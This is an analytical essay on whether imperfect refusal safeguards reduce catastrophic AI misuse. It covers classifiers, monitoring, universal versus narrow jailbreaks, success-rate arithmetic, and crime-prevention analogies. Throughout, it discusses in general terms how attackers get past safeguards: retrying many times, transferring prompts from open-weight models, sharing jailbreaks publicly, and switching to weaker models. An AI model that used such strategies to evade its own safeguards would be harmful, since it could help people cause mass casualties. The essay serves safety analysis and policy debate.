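# Whether Imperfect Refusal Safeguards Still Reduce Catastrophic AI Misuse

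## What refusal safeguards do and how they fail

Refusal safeguards make an AI system decline dangerous requests. Some work through training, which shapes how the model itself responds, and others through filtering, in which a separate program blocks a request or an answer. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and other developers use both because a model that can help a biologist fix a failed experiment, or help a programmer find a flaw in software, can give similar help to someone who intends harm. The gravest concern is catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass casualties or damage of comparable scale. The usual example is a biological weapon.

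Testers keep getting past refusal safeguards. People disagree about whether imperfect safeguards still reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure and how much harm a failure does.

### One dangerous request, from training to account ban

When someone asks a chat assistant for help making a biological weapon, what happens next depends largely on work the developer did months earlier.

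A language model first learns to predict text from a vast body of writing, and its developer then trains it in how to behave. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, gives an overview of the usual methods in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). Developers train the model to imitate example conversations in which the right reply to a bioweapon question is a refusal. They also ask people to choose between alternative answers, and reward the model for producing the preferred kind. In some versions, another AI system makes the choices using a written set of principles. A few developers also search for prompts that fool the model and train it on those.

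None of these safeguards removes knowledge from the model. The Forum describes safety training as changing a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capability, which is why a modest amount of further training can undo it. Developers can try to filter hazardous material out of the training data, but much of the same biology is useful for vaccine research, and a model may infer the missing material from what remains. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 illustrates the gap between capability and behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company built two products on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is for a small number of trusted partners who do defensive security work.

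A system like Fable 5 also uses a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads the user's request and the model's response and blocks whatever it judges dangerous. Classifiers learn from written rules. To revise its biology classifier, Anthropic redrafted the document that sets out blocked and allowed content, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the document and retrained the classifier on it, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Some classifiers instead work on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes adding classifiers of this kind to detect cyber abuse.

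When a classifier triggers on Fable 5, the user sees a notice, and Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, takes over the request. At launch this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

In some fields, dangerous and ordinary requests look alike, which makes it hard for a classifier to separate them. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four bands. Writing ransomware falls in the prohibited band. Below it is "high-risk dual use", work that security professionals do under contract and criminals do without one, such as breaking into a network to see whether it can be done. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block both. They also block a large fraction of the next band, low-risk work that mostly serves defenders, and sometimes block plainly benign requests such as debugging. This overblocking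 comes from a safety margin. The developer deliberately sets the classifier to block some probably harmless requests so that it will still block a dangerous request it slightly misjudges. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 larger than in any earlier launch and accepted that it would affect more innocent users.

If the model answers the request anyway, the developer still has a record of it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company requires customer data for Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days so that its staff can study jailbreaks and shut them down. Reviewers and automated systems search such logs for patterns that no single message reveals, such as a user repeatedly returning to the same sensitive subject. The Forum warns that it is hard to define an abusive pattern without intruding on privacy or flagging honest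 research. Developers can use what they find to adjust the live system. OpenAI, for example, gives accounts that it assesses as higher risk a stricter model that refuses a broader range of requests.

As a last step, OpenAI may disable the user's account, ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, according to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, which summarizes a company statement.

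Training and classifiers act before the user receives an answer. Log review happens afterward and cannot retract the answer, so it protects best against projects that need many answers over days or weeks, which probably includes most attempts to build a weapon. These safeguards can also interfere with each other. The Forum raises the possibility that an outright refusal prompts an attacker to try something else, making the misuse harder to detect. In that case, quiet monitoring might sometimes work better than refusing.

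### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its refusal safeguards. Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. In Anthropic's grading, a minor jailbreak only gets responses within the safety margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak extracts only one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of dangerous requests, so the user can ask many questions without finding a new jailbreak each time.

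The British government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Some malicious requests needed no jailbreak, because protection was uneven even within a single category of misuse. Four leading chatbots at first refused investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, who then obtained an attack plan from each in under 12 hours, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*.

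No developer claims to have a jailbreak-proof model. In its June 2026 statement, written on the day a government order forced it to suspend Fable 5, Anthropic said it suspected that perfect resistance is "not currently possible for any model provider". No tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the company thought it likely that somebody eventually would. It said it aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to catch the ones that succeed.

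### Success rate and effort

Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain the forbidden answer. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, reports this rate as the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed rates of 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on attacks seeking help with chemical weapons.

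An attacker can try again after a refusal. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance reaches 50% after about 12 attempts at a 5.7% success rate, and after about 50 attempts at 1.4%. These figures show only how quickly a small rate can add up, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, and a developer may notice repeated attempts and close the account. Gray Swan's own tests also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

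The rate also depends on which attacks the testers chose. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. That is a large gain against the attacks in the set, but a success rate does not measure how long a skilled person would need to devise an attack outside it.

Safeguards can also be measured by attacker effort, meaning the time, skill and money needed to get past them. AISI found a universal jailbreak for each of two leading systems released six months apart. The two attacks worked about equally well, so the systems look the same by success rate, but the later one took an expert roughly 40 times as much effort to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a research organisation that also tests safeguards, ranks models by how much money an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak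 them reliably.

Finding a jailbreak and using one also take different amounts of effort. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks scores them separately, as "discoverability" (how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique) and "ease of weaponization" (how much work remains once they have it). A method that took a specialist months to work out may take others almost no effort to copy after someone posts it online, at least until the developer blocks it. Measurements in expert hours therefore reflect the effort for an attacker who has to find the jailbreak alone.

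### Uplift

A model may comply with a dangerous request and still provide little uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with the tools they already have. AISI's figures for the more defended of its two systems come with the caveat that compliance does not show that the information was accurate or that a novice could use it.

In one study of uplift, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for a virology procedure. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If, say, 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that odds ratio would mean about 34% in the other group. That is a big difference, but this was a written exercise, and a person with feasible instructions still has to carry them out.

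The choice of comparison matters as much as the result, because the tools people already have keep improving. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw when no other tool could would rate as severe, but one that gets a model to do the same today scores zero because every scanner now detects the flaw.

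The Frontier Model Forum has built the principle into a draft rating scheme for jailbreaks, which was open for comment until 21 December 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing models and tools, and three if the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. The capability gain score sets a minimum and a maximum for the overall rating, however clever the technique.

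A safeguard can therefore prevent only the harm that the model would have added. If a library or a less guarded chatbot supplies the same help, even a perfect refusal protects nobody, so a failed one does little harm. If the model is the first to offer a dangerous ability, a failure matters a great deal until other tools offer it too. The harm also depends on who is asking. Anthropic's scale gives a lower score to output that mixes good and bad answers, because the attacker then needs expertise to tell them apart, which a novice lacks.

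### One success or many

How much a leak matters also depends on the type of harm. In most cybercrime, damage grows with the number of successes, such as ransomware infections or stolen passwords. In other cases, such as a biological attack, one success could kill many people.

If a safeguard stops nine attempts in ten and criminals make a thousand attempts at fraud, a hundred get through and losses fall by about nine tenths, which most people would call a good result. If ten people seriously seek help with a weapon that could start a pandemic, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets past the same safeguard is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, though that person would still be a long way from carrying out an attack. The expected number of successes falls by the same proportion in both cases, but each remaining success could do far more damage in the second. Dario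 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of science and biology in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death", a remark quoted in The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

Universal jailbreaks are worrying for both kinds of harm. Anthropic notes that a jailbreak that generalises lets an attacker repeat an attack at scale, which is how volume harm grows. It adds that when harm depends on completing several steps, a broad jailbreak is more likely to work for all of them. This matters for biological weapons, which take many steps to make.

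A single successful cyberattack could also be catastrophic, so the distinction is not one between biology and computing. Anthropic's example of the most severe class of jailbreak is one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems.

People who accept all of this still disagree about how much imperfect refusals help. Some hold that making misuse more difficult and expensive prevents most of it, because most people who would try it have little skill, time or money. Others hold that only near-perfect robustness helps against mass-casualty attacks, because a determined attacker needs to get through only once. A third group thinks imperfect refusals do reduce the risk if developers and governments combine them with other safeguards, each of which can catch some of what the others miss.

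## The case that raising the cost of misuse prevents most of it

People who hold the first of these views think the friction a refusal safeguard adds is enough to prevent most misuse, though not all of it. Friction here means any added effort, delay or risk that makes misuse harder without making it impossible.

The argument starts from the differences among would-be misusers. Of the people who might ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, some are curious, some are briefly angry and a few have a firm plan. They also differ in technical skill, patience and fear of arrest. Each would give up once the trouble outweighed what they hoped to gain. A safeguard that takes an hour to beat stops everyone who would quit within the hour, and one that takes a week stops many more. If most people are weakly committed, even a modest obstacle sharply reduces the number of attempts, although somebody can always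 get past it.

The argument may be stronger for weapons than for ordinary crime. Novices stand to gain most from an AI system, but many are also poorly placed to defeat its safeguards, because getting an answer and judging it are separate skills. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) reports that most of the company's expert red teamers, who try to break its safeguards, lack the biology to judge whether an answer is harmful, while most biologists have little experience of exploiting models. OpenAI paired them up. An attacker needs both skills or a partner, and a partner might go to the police. However, partners may become easier to find, because an online forum that trades jailbreaks could be what criminologists call an "offender convergence setting", a place where co-offenders meet (the term appears in *Deviant Machines*, 2026).

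Making misuse harder might help even where skilled users can remove a safeguard altogether. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) analyses this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, by comparing a release with default safeguards to a release of the same model with almost none. The gain from safeguards is the opportunistic misuse they deter, plus any reduction in irreversible harm. The loss is the delay to people who use the model for defence, plus any other benefit forgone. Either can be larger, so the paper shows that removable safeguards can be worthwhile but not whether they are.

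### How offenders weigh effort, risk and reward

The friction view comes from situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology that tries to change the circumstances in which people offend rather than their character. Ronald Clarke and Derek Cornish did much to develop it. Clarke's *Situational crime prevention* (1980) described the conventional wisdom against this approach, which held that physical obstacles merely suppress the impulse to offend, and that the impulse then comes out on another occasion, perhaps in a more harmful form.

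Clarke's 1983 definition of situational crime prevention, which Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher* reprints, includes reducing the opportunities for crime and increasing its risks "as perceived by a wide range of offenders". Perception matters for AI misuse too, because an attacker notices a refusal at once, while quiet log review deters only people who know or suspect that it happens. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites deterrence research finding that offenders respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the harshness of the penalty, so a minor but reliable consequence may deter more misuse than a remote chance of prison.

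*Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke, 2003) describes two stages of decision. A person first comes, over time, to see crime as an acceptable way to get what they want. They then weigh the effort, risk and reward of each particular crime. Situational prevention takes the motive as given and tries to influence the second decision.

Cornish and Clarke also distinguish types of offender. Predatory offenders have few scruples and are committed to crime, and the realistic goal with the professionals among them is to reduce their crimes rather than prevent them all. Mundane offenders are basically law-abiding people who sometimes pilfer at work or drive home drunk, and who need an excuse to do it. Provoked offenders would not act unless something in the situation pushed them. Beginners are unskilled, ambivalent and easy to dissuade, so making crime harder should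 work best on them.

But in the same passage, Cornish and Clarke warn that easily dissuaded people may not be among the more serious or persistent offenders, and that anyone who forgets this will expect too much of prevention. They were discussing softer techniques, such as appeals to conscience, but the warning also applies to an AI developer who counts the people who gave up.

### Five groups of techniques and their AI counterparts

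Cornish and Clarke sorted 25 crime prevention techniques into five groups, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* lists examples of each. Criminologists devised the techniques for cars, shops and football grounds, so their AI counterparts are analogies, some much closer than others.

Among crime prevention measures, those that increase the effort of a crime, such as steering column locks, entry phones and security tags on merchandise, are the most similar to AI safeguards. Refusal training and classifiers that read requests work like locks. A classifier that reads the model's answer before the user sees it works like a security tag checked at a shop's exit, and developers control access, as an entry phone does, by vetting scientists who want a less restricted model. The comparison fails in one respect, because jailbreaks can be copied.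 A thief who breaks one steering lock still has to break the next, whereas a universal jailbreak is more like a master key that its finder can post online for free.

Other techniques, such as burglar alarms, security guards and identity cards for taxi drivers, increase the risk of getting caught. AI developers can monitor logs, ban accounts and, in extreme cases, report users to the police. Anonymity weakens these measures, because an attacker can open another account or spread a project across several. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests making disposable identities harder to use, for example with stronger identity or payment checks. Even then, losing an account is a much lighter penalty than arrest.

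Shops reduce the reward of theft with tags that stain stolen clothes with ink. OpenAI does something similar when it trains models to answer sensitive biology questions in general terms, without the practical detail a novice would need. Jailbreaks sometimes reduce the reward by accident, because the trick that gets past the safeguard can also make the answer worse, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. Reducing rewards also includes disrupting markets for stolen goods, and Anthropic pays contractors to watch black markets for jailbreaks. But while ink spoils the clothes a thief wants, a less useful answer doesn't make an attack any less attractive to someone seeking a weapon.

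A fourth group of measures aims to reduce provocations, usually by sparing people frustration through efficient queues or less crowded pubs. The AI counterpart is a narrow safeguard that seldom annoys honest users. Anthropic expects people to have less incentive to look for jailbreaks if its classifiers block few subjects and users with legitimate needs can apply for exemptions. That might reduce the supply of jailbreaks, but it does not change the mind of a person who wants a weapon. The group also includes repairing vandalism quickly and censoring details of criminals' methods, both meant to discourage imitation. Developers do much the same when they patch jailbreaks quickly and keep the details secret.

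Posted rules and reminders that "shoplifting is stealing" remove excuses. Usage policies and refusal notices do the same in AI, and vetted access gives researchers a legitimate way to get what they need. A notice might stop a curious user who had not thought about what the request meant. It seems very unlikely to stop someone who has decided on mass murder, and Cornish and Clarke expected that removing excuses or provocations would have little effect on committed offenders.

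### Anthropic's significant obstacles

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) applies similar reasoning to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the company's policy, AI Safety Level 3 protections apply when a model could significantly help people with only a basic scientific or technical background obtain or use such weapons, or when the company cannot rule this out. The policy asks for protection that is "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and rejected a stricter reading that would require safeguards to be 100% effective.

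Anthropic set out to make universal jailbreaks scarce because it thinks a non-expert attacker would need one. It expects such a person's weapon project to last weeks or months and to require dozens of answers, so a narrow jailbreak would help little. The attacker would need a universal jailbreak whose answers are still detailed and correct, which Anthropic calls a "highly effective universal jailbreak". When the company wrote its standard, anyone could find universal jailbreaks and almost anyone could use them.

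Anthropic had some evidence that its classifiers worked. In a public challenge, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four answered all eight. Those four spent an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33 hours each. However, the test used an earlier system. The classifiers Anthropic released were smaller and were designed to wrongly block fewer requests, so they may be easier to beat.

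Anthropic also tries to limit how long jailbreaks keep working. It pays up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, or up to $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needs 50 hours to find one. It can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. In one experiment, it trained a classifier on variations of earlier jailbreaks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

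Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. How much protection this would provide depends on how attackers use the days when a jailbreak is available. In a two-month project, one day in ten gives about six days, and somebody could ask dozens of questions in a single day. Anthropic thinks that novices benefit far more from advice throughout a project, in which case the days without a jailbreak would stall their work. But it is not confident about how likely a novice is to get a good plan quickly and carry it out without further help.

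The public jailbreak is the most important of the seven routes to misuse that Anthropic considered. An attacker might also find a private jailbreak, buy one, abuse a vetted customer's exemption, steal the model, use a stolen copy that someone else has made available, or gather what they need through harmless-looking questions. Anthropic judged these other six routes unlikely. For example, to benefit from a private jailbreak, an attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks online. The company acknowledges that its protection is weaker where an attacker needs only a little guidance, and against routes to a weapon that it did not focus on. It also says that nobody can yet quantify the risk in a well-grounded way.

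OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) starts from a similar premise. The company and outside specialists mapped the stages of making a biological weapon and identified critical steps, where failure would significantly slow an attacker or deter them entirely. OpenAI, too, expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questioning. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out in *Risky Business* that such long projects make detection and intervention feasible.

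However, OpenAI claims more than Anthropic does. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires it only to minimise such risks "sufficiently" before release, but the system card asserts that, with the safeguards in place, users cannot cause severe harm by the routes OpenAI studied. Those routes include help for experts, on whom friction should work less well. A month earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI safety lead said the company needed "near perfection", with human monitors to catch what automated systems miss. OpenAI therefore reasons about attackers much as supporters of the friction view do, but holds itself to a standard closer to that of their opponents.

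### Marginal attackers, fresh effort and substitutes

Friction prevents most misuse only if many attackers are close enough to giving up that a few more hours of work or a little more risk would stop them. Even then, harm may fall less than attempts do. Suppose 100 people seek help with a weapon. Ninety are casual, and each has a 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack with the model's help. Ten are committed, and each has a 2% chance. A safeguard that deters 90% of the casual group and 20% of the committed group cuts attempts by 83%, from 100 to 17. The expected number of attacks falls by only 42%, from 0.29 to about 0.17, because most of the risk came from the committed group, few of whom were deterred. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate how much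 such barriers dissuade people.

The case also depends on each attacker having to do the work again, and people who copy a posted jailbreak do not. Some of the work does recur, though. In Anthropic's challenge, even people whose strategy had already answered seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours of active effort for the last one. They also had a grader scoring their answers, which a real attacker would lack. Still, this extra work lasts only as long as the developer keeps finding and patching the jailbreaks people share.

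Lastly, a blocked attacker must have no easy substitute. Criminologists use "displacement" to mean a blocked offender's move to another method, target, time or tool, and Cornish and Clarke accept that some techniques may send motivated offenders to "greener pastures". FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safeguards vary so much between companies that an attacker stopped by one model could switch to a weaker one. If one model takes 50 hours to jailbreak and an equally useful one takes one hour, the stronger safeguard adds only about an hour to the project, plus the time spent finding the weaker model.

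Anthropic's seven routes all concern its own models, so its argument does not settle this. The company also measures harm against a world in which attackers have only the tools of 2023, so its model's help counts as dangerous even if a rival's newer chatbot would give the same help. This baseline is a cautious way to decide when a model needs safeguards, but it does not measure how many attacks the safeguards prevent. If the only alternatives are much less capable, an attacker who switches gets worse help, so the safeguard still reduces the risk.

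## The case that only near-perfect robustness prevents mass-casualty attacks

People who hold this view judge a safeguard by the few attackers who get past it. They ask for near-perfect robustness, where robustness is how well a safeguard withstands deliberate attempts to beat it.

In December 2023, AI safety researcher Aidan O'Gara argued that AI might help someone cause a catastrophe, most plausibly through biological terrorism, and that a model with this ability should consistently refuse to help. Models at the time did not, and undergraduates in an MIT class had already got past chatbots' refusals and obtained advice about pandemic pathogens within an hour. O'Gara also doubted that researchers would solve the problem soon. After a decade and thousands of papers on robustness, the best image classifiers still failed on three pictures in ten in one standard test, even though the attacker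 could make only limited changes. His argument assumed that companies would host the most dangerous models themselves and that malicious people would be able to use them.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) went further in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, arguing from theory that training which weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it "is not safe" against adversarial prompts. Their result concerns whether such prompts exist, not how long an attacker would need to find one, and it covers the trained model but not any classifiers around it. The OpenAI safety lead who called for "near perfection" in 2025 had a similar standard in mind. In June 2026, the US government reportedly told Anthropic that it could reopen Fable 5 if it made the model un-jailbreakable. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel dismissed that demand as rhetoric in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models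 Aren’t a Thing*, arguing that a developer can reduce the risk and keep it low but cannot eliminate it.

### One success is enough

A successful biological attack can do far more damage than a successful fraud. Supporters of near-perfect robustness add that the damage is permanent. A bank can refund defrauded customers and fix the weakness, but nobody can reverse a pandemic. These supporters therefore think percentages borrowed from ordinary crime prevention are misleading here.

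Partial protection is still useful when the stakes are high, though. Suppose an attack would kill a million people, and a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.5%. Expected deaths fall from 10,000 a year to 5,000. The same reduction in risk prevents more expected deaths if an attack could kill more people. The safeguard would achieve nothing only if everyone it blocked got through later, so the argument that only near-perfect robustness prevents attacks depends on further claims about how persistent attackers are and how easily they can try again.

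It also matters what counts as a successful bypass of safeguards, because one forbidden answer is not enough to build a weapon. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports experts' estimates of how many people could carry out a biological attack, given the skill, equipment and long unsupervised laboratory access required. One expert estimated that about 1,000 people in academia have access, but lowered the number to between 40 and 70 after allowing for a particularly difficult step. The experts disagreed about how hard that step is and whether colleagues would notice the work.

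An AI system could teach an attacker some of the missing skill, but it cannot supply a laboratory. This supports the friction view for most people who ask. However, a single good answer could be enough for someone who already has a laboratory and lacks one piece of knowledge. The number of answers an attacker needs is therefore one of the main points in dispute, and Anthropic's estimate of dozens applies only to novices.

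### Small failure rates and repeated tries

A safeguard that stops 99% of tries may not stop an attacker who can try a hundred times. The first section gave the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that a single try succeeds. Each try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is the remainder.

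If each independent try has a *p* = 1% chance of success, the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in *n* = 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If *p* = 0.01%, it is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. Making each try a hundred times less likely to succeed turns a safeguard that usually fails into one that usually holds against an attacker who stops at 100 tries.

| Chance of success per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
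|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If each try has a small, independent probability *p* of getting past a safeguard, someone who makes 1/*p* tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With far fewer tries, the chance is roughly the number of tries times *p*. Keeping it below 1% against someone who can make 10,000 tries therefore requires a failure rate of about one in a million per try.

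Testers can easily miss failure rates that are small but still dangerous. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open-weight model from 2023, without using any jailbreak. When they sent each request once, none of their three scoring methods found a success. They then generated 100 answers to each request, and a scoring model that looks for specific and convincing answers found at least one success for half of the requests. If every request had the same chance of success per try, that chance would be about 0.7%, and sending all 50 requests once would produce no successes about 70% of the time.

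The experiment probably overstates the danger. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and picking the best of 100 answers gives the scoring model 100 chances to make a mistake. The tested model also had no classifiers protecting it. But the experiment shows that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

Real tries are rarely independent, and the formula can err in either direction. One reason is that requests differ in difficulty. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the chance of success vary from request to request. The share of requests that resist all *n* tries then shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power −α, where α is positive and is smaller when the model almost never answers many of the requests. This is much slower than the simple formula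 implies. The values used to test the paper's method give an average chance of 9% per try. If all requests shared that chance, 100 tries would succeed on over 99.9% of them. With the variation, 100 tries succeed on about 74%, and 1,000 tries on about 89%.

So if the most dangerous requests are also the hardest to unlock, as a developer would intend, repeated attempts help an attacker less than the table suggests. Feng and colleagues also found that a low success rate on the first try can be misleading. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method started behind another but overtook it by the fifteenth try.

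Attackers also learn from the responses they get. Someone whose first messages have a 0.01% chance of working may notice which wording gets a partial answer and build on it until the chance is 1%. This moves them from the bottom row of the table to the top, so a single fixed *p* doesn't describe their attempts.

Developers also learn from failed tries, which lowers the attacker's odds. Suppose each failed try carries a probability *d* that the developer closes the account. Even with unlimited tries, the attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). With *p* = 1% and *d* = 5%, it is about 17%, whereas without bans it would approach certainty. With *p* = 0.01%, it is about 0.2%. The 5% is an invented figure, and an attacker who can easily open new accounts gets a fresh start each time. Still, the repeated-tries argument is strongest when developers don't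 monitor for misuse.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts an attacker who needs only one success in many tries with a stricter test in which every try has to work. Someone working on a weapon falls between these cases, because they need many different answers but can repeat each question until they get one. If they need 50 answers and each try succeeds 1% of the time, they should expect to make about 5,000 tries. At 0.01%, they should expect to make about 500,000. The extra tries don't guarantee safety, because software can send the messages, but they give the developer far more to notice. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because every answer after the first takes almost no extra effort.

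### The people who keep trying

The friction view depends on most would-be attackers giving up. Critics reply that the people who give up are the ones who were least likely to do harm, so those who persist are more dangerous on average. In the previous section's invented example of 100 attackers, the average chance of carrying out an attack is 0.29% among everyone who seeks help before the safeguard and about 1% among the 17 who persist after it. A developer who reports that attempts have fallen by 83% is therefore mostly counting people who posed little threat.

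Selection also distorts the evidence in developers' own logs. Careless users leave obvious evidence, while a careful group may look like a small biotechnology firm. If the logs show many blocked amateurs and no professionals, the professionals may be absent, or the developer may be failing to recognise them.

However, the 17 who persist were already among the original 100, so selection adds no dangerous people and the total risk still falls. Imperfect safeguards would barely help, as the critics claim, only if nearly all of the risk came from people whom no realistic amount of effort would deter.

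A group can also be committed to mass killing but lack the skill to carry it out. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, scientifically trained recruits and a firm intention to kill, yet its attempts to make biological weapons failed. A group like that might have gained a great deal from an AI system, so refusing to help it would matter. But it could also have paid somebody to find a jailbreak, and it had already spent years on its projects, so a week's delay would have meant little.

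### Shared jailbreaks

Shared jailbreaks weaken the friction view further, because copying one takes far less effort than finding it. If a specialist spends 50 hours finding a universal jailbreak and 100 people use it, that averages half an hour of work per user. Those users need none of the specialist's skill, and the specialist need not want to hurt anyone, since hobbyists publish jailbreaks for the challenge or for recognition.

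*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, suggests how much time a ready-made attack can save. Testers jailbroke one model in about ten minutes because they already knew of a public attack that worked on it. A model released six months later took them over seven hours. These times match the 40-fold gap AISI reported, so they probably come from the same tests. The speaker credited the improvement to developers' effort and investment rather than to smarter models, but added that the testers had still jailbroken every model they tried.

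A jailbreak developed on one model can also work on another. O'Gara cited Zou and colleagues (2023), who used an open-weight model to develop prompts that cause misbehaviour and then tried them on hosted models. The prompts worked in 46.9% of attempts on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Practising on a downloaded model leaves no trace in any company's logs, which weakens the reply that developers will notice the attempts.

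Developers answer that they patch the jailbreaks they know about, often within days. The more widely a jailbreak spreads, the sooner the developer is likely to see it, so a public jailbreak mostly helps people who are ready to use it that week. A small group that keeps its jailbreak private can use it for longer, but has fewer people to share the work of finding it.

O'Gara thought patching had a more basic limit. Companies had blocked the prompts that Zou and colleagues published, but anyone could use the same technique to generate an almost unlimited supply of new ones. Whether patching works therefore depends on whether the developer fixes the method or only the example. Anthropic's experiment with training on variations of earlier jailbreaks suggests that a developer can sometimes fix the method, but 0.53% of attacks still succeeded, which is far more than one in a million.

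### Universal jailbreaks as the test

Anthropic's case rests largely on keeping universal jailbreaks rare. When the company revised its safety policy in early 2026, critics argued that this was the wrong test for the most worrying attackers. A novice who copies from a forum needs one jailbreak that works for everything, but a group with its own skilled jailbreakers can look for a new narrow one for each question. One critic guessed that jailbreaking any model would take about ten hours, a tiny part of the time a weapon project takes, and so would only slightly inconvenience a serious attacker.

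A defender of the safeguards conceded that focusing on universal jailbreaks is not well justified against a group that can do its own jailbreaking, but objected that the example behind the ten-hour guess involved a chemical weapon, while the safeguards covered only biological ones. The people who produced the example agreed that they had missed this. They said they had later bypassed the biology filters too, using a general method that took about 40 hours of work, and that the developer had fixed the flaw after they reported it.

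Two further objections concern how useful narrow jailbreaks are to an attacker. Searching for one means sending many suspicious messages, which makes detection more likely. The attacker also has to know when they have succeeded, and a group without the relevant expertise may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. These objections apply most to novices and least to a group with a trained biologist, the group the critics have in mind.

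The choice of test matters because a group needs a new narrow jailbreak for each question but only one universal jailbreak for all of them. Suppose a project needs 50 answers. If each narrow jailbreak takes ten hours, the group needs 500 hours, or about three months of one person's full-time work, compared with perhaps 50 hours for a universal jailbreak. If each narrow jailbreak takes one hour, both routes take 50 hours, and the rarity of universal jailbreaks gives no protection against this group. The time per answer probably falls with practice, and someone who can reliably unlock the next question in a few minutes has in effect found a universal method. A useful test would therefore measure how long a skilled team takes to get a whole set of correct answers by any means, as well as whether one prompt unlocks all of them.

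### Needing near-perfection to be safe, and needing it to help at all

The arguments above support the claim that only near-perfect safeguards would reduce the risk of a mass-casualty attack to a level most people would accept. A safeguard that leaves the risk above that level can still be well worth having, though some people conclude that anything short of near-perfect is worthless.

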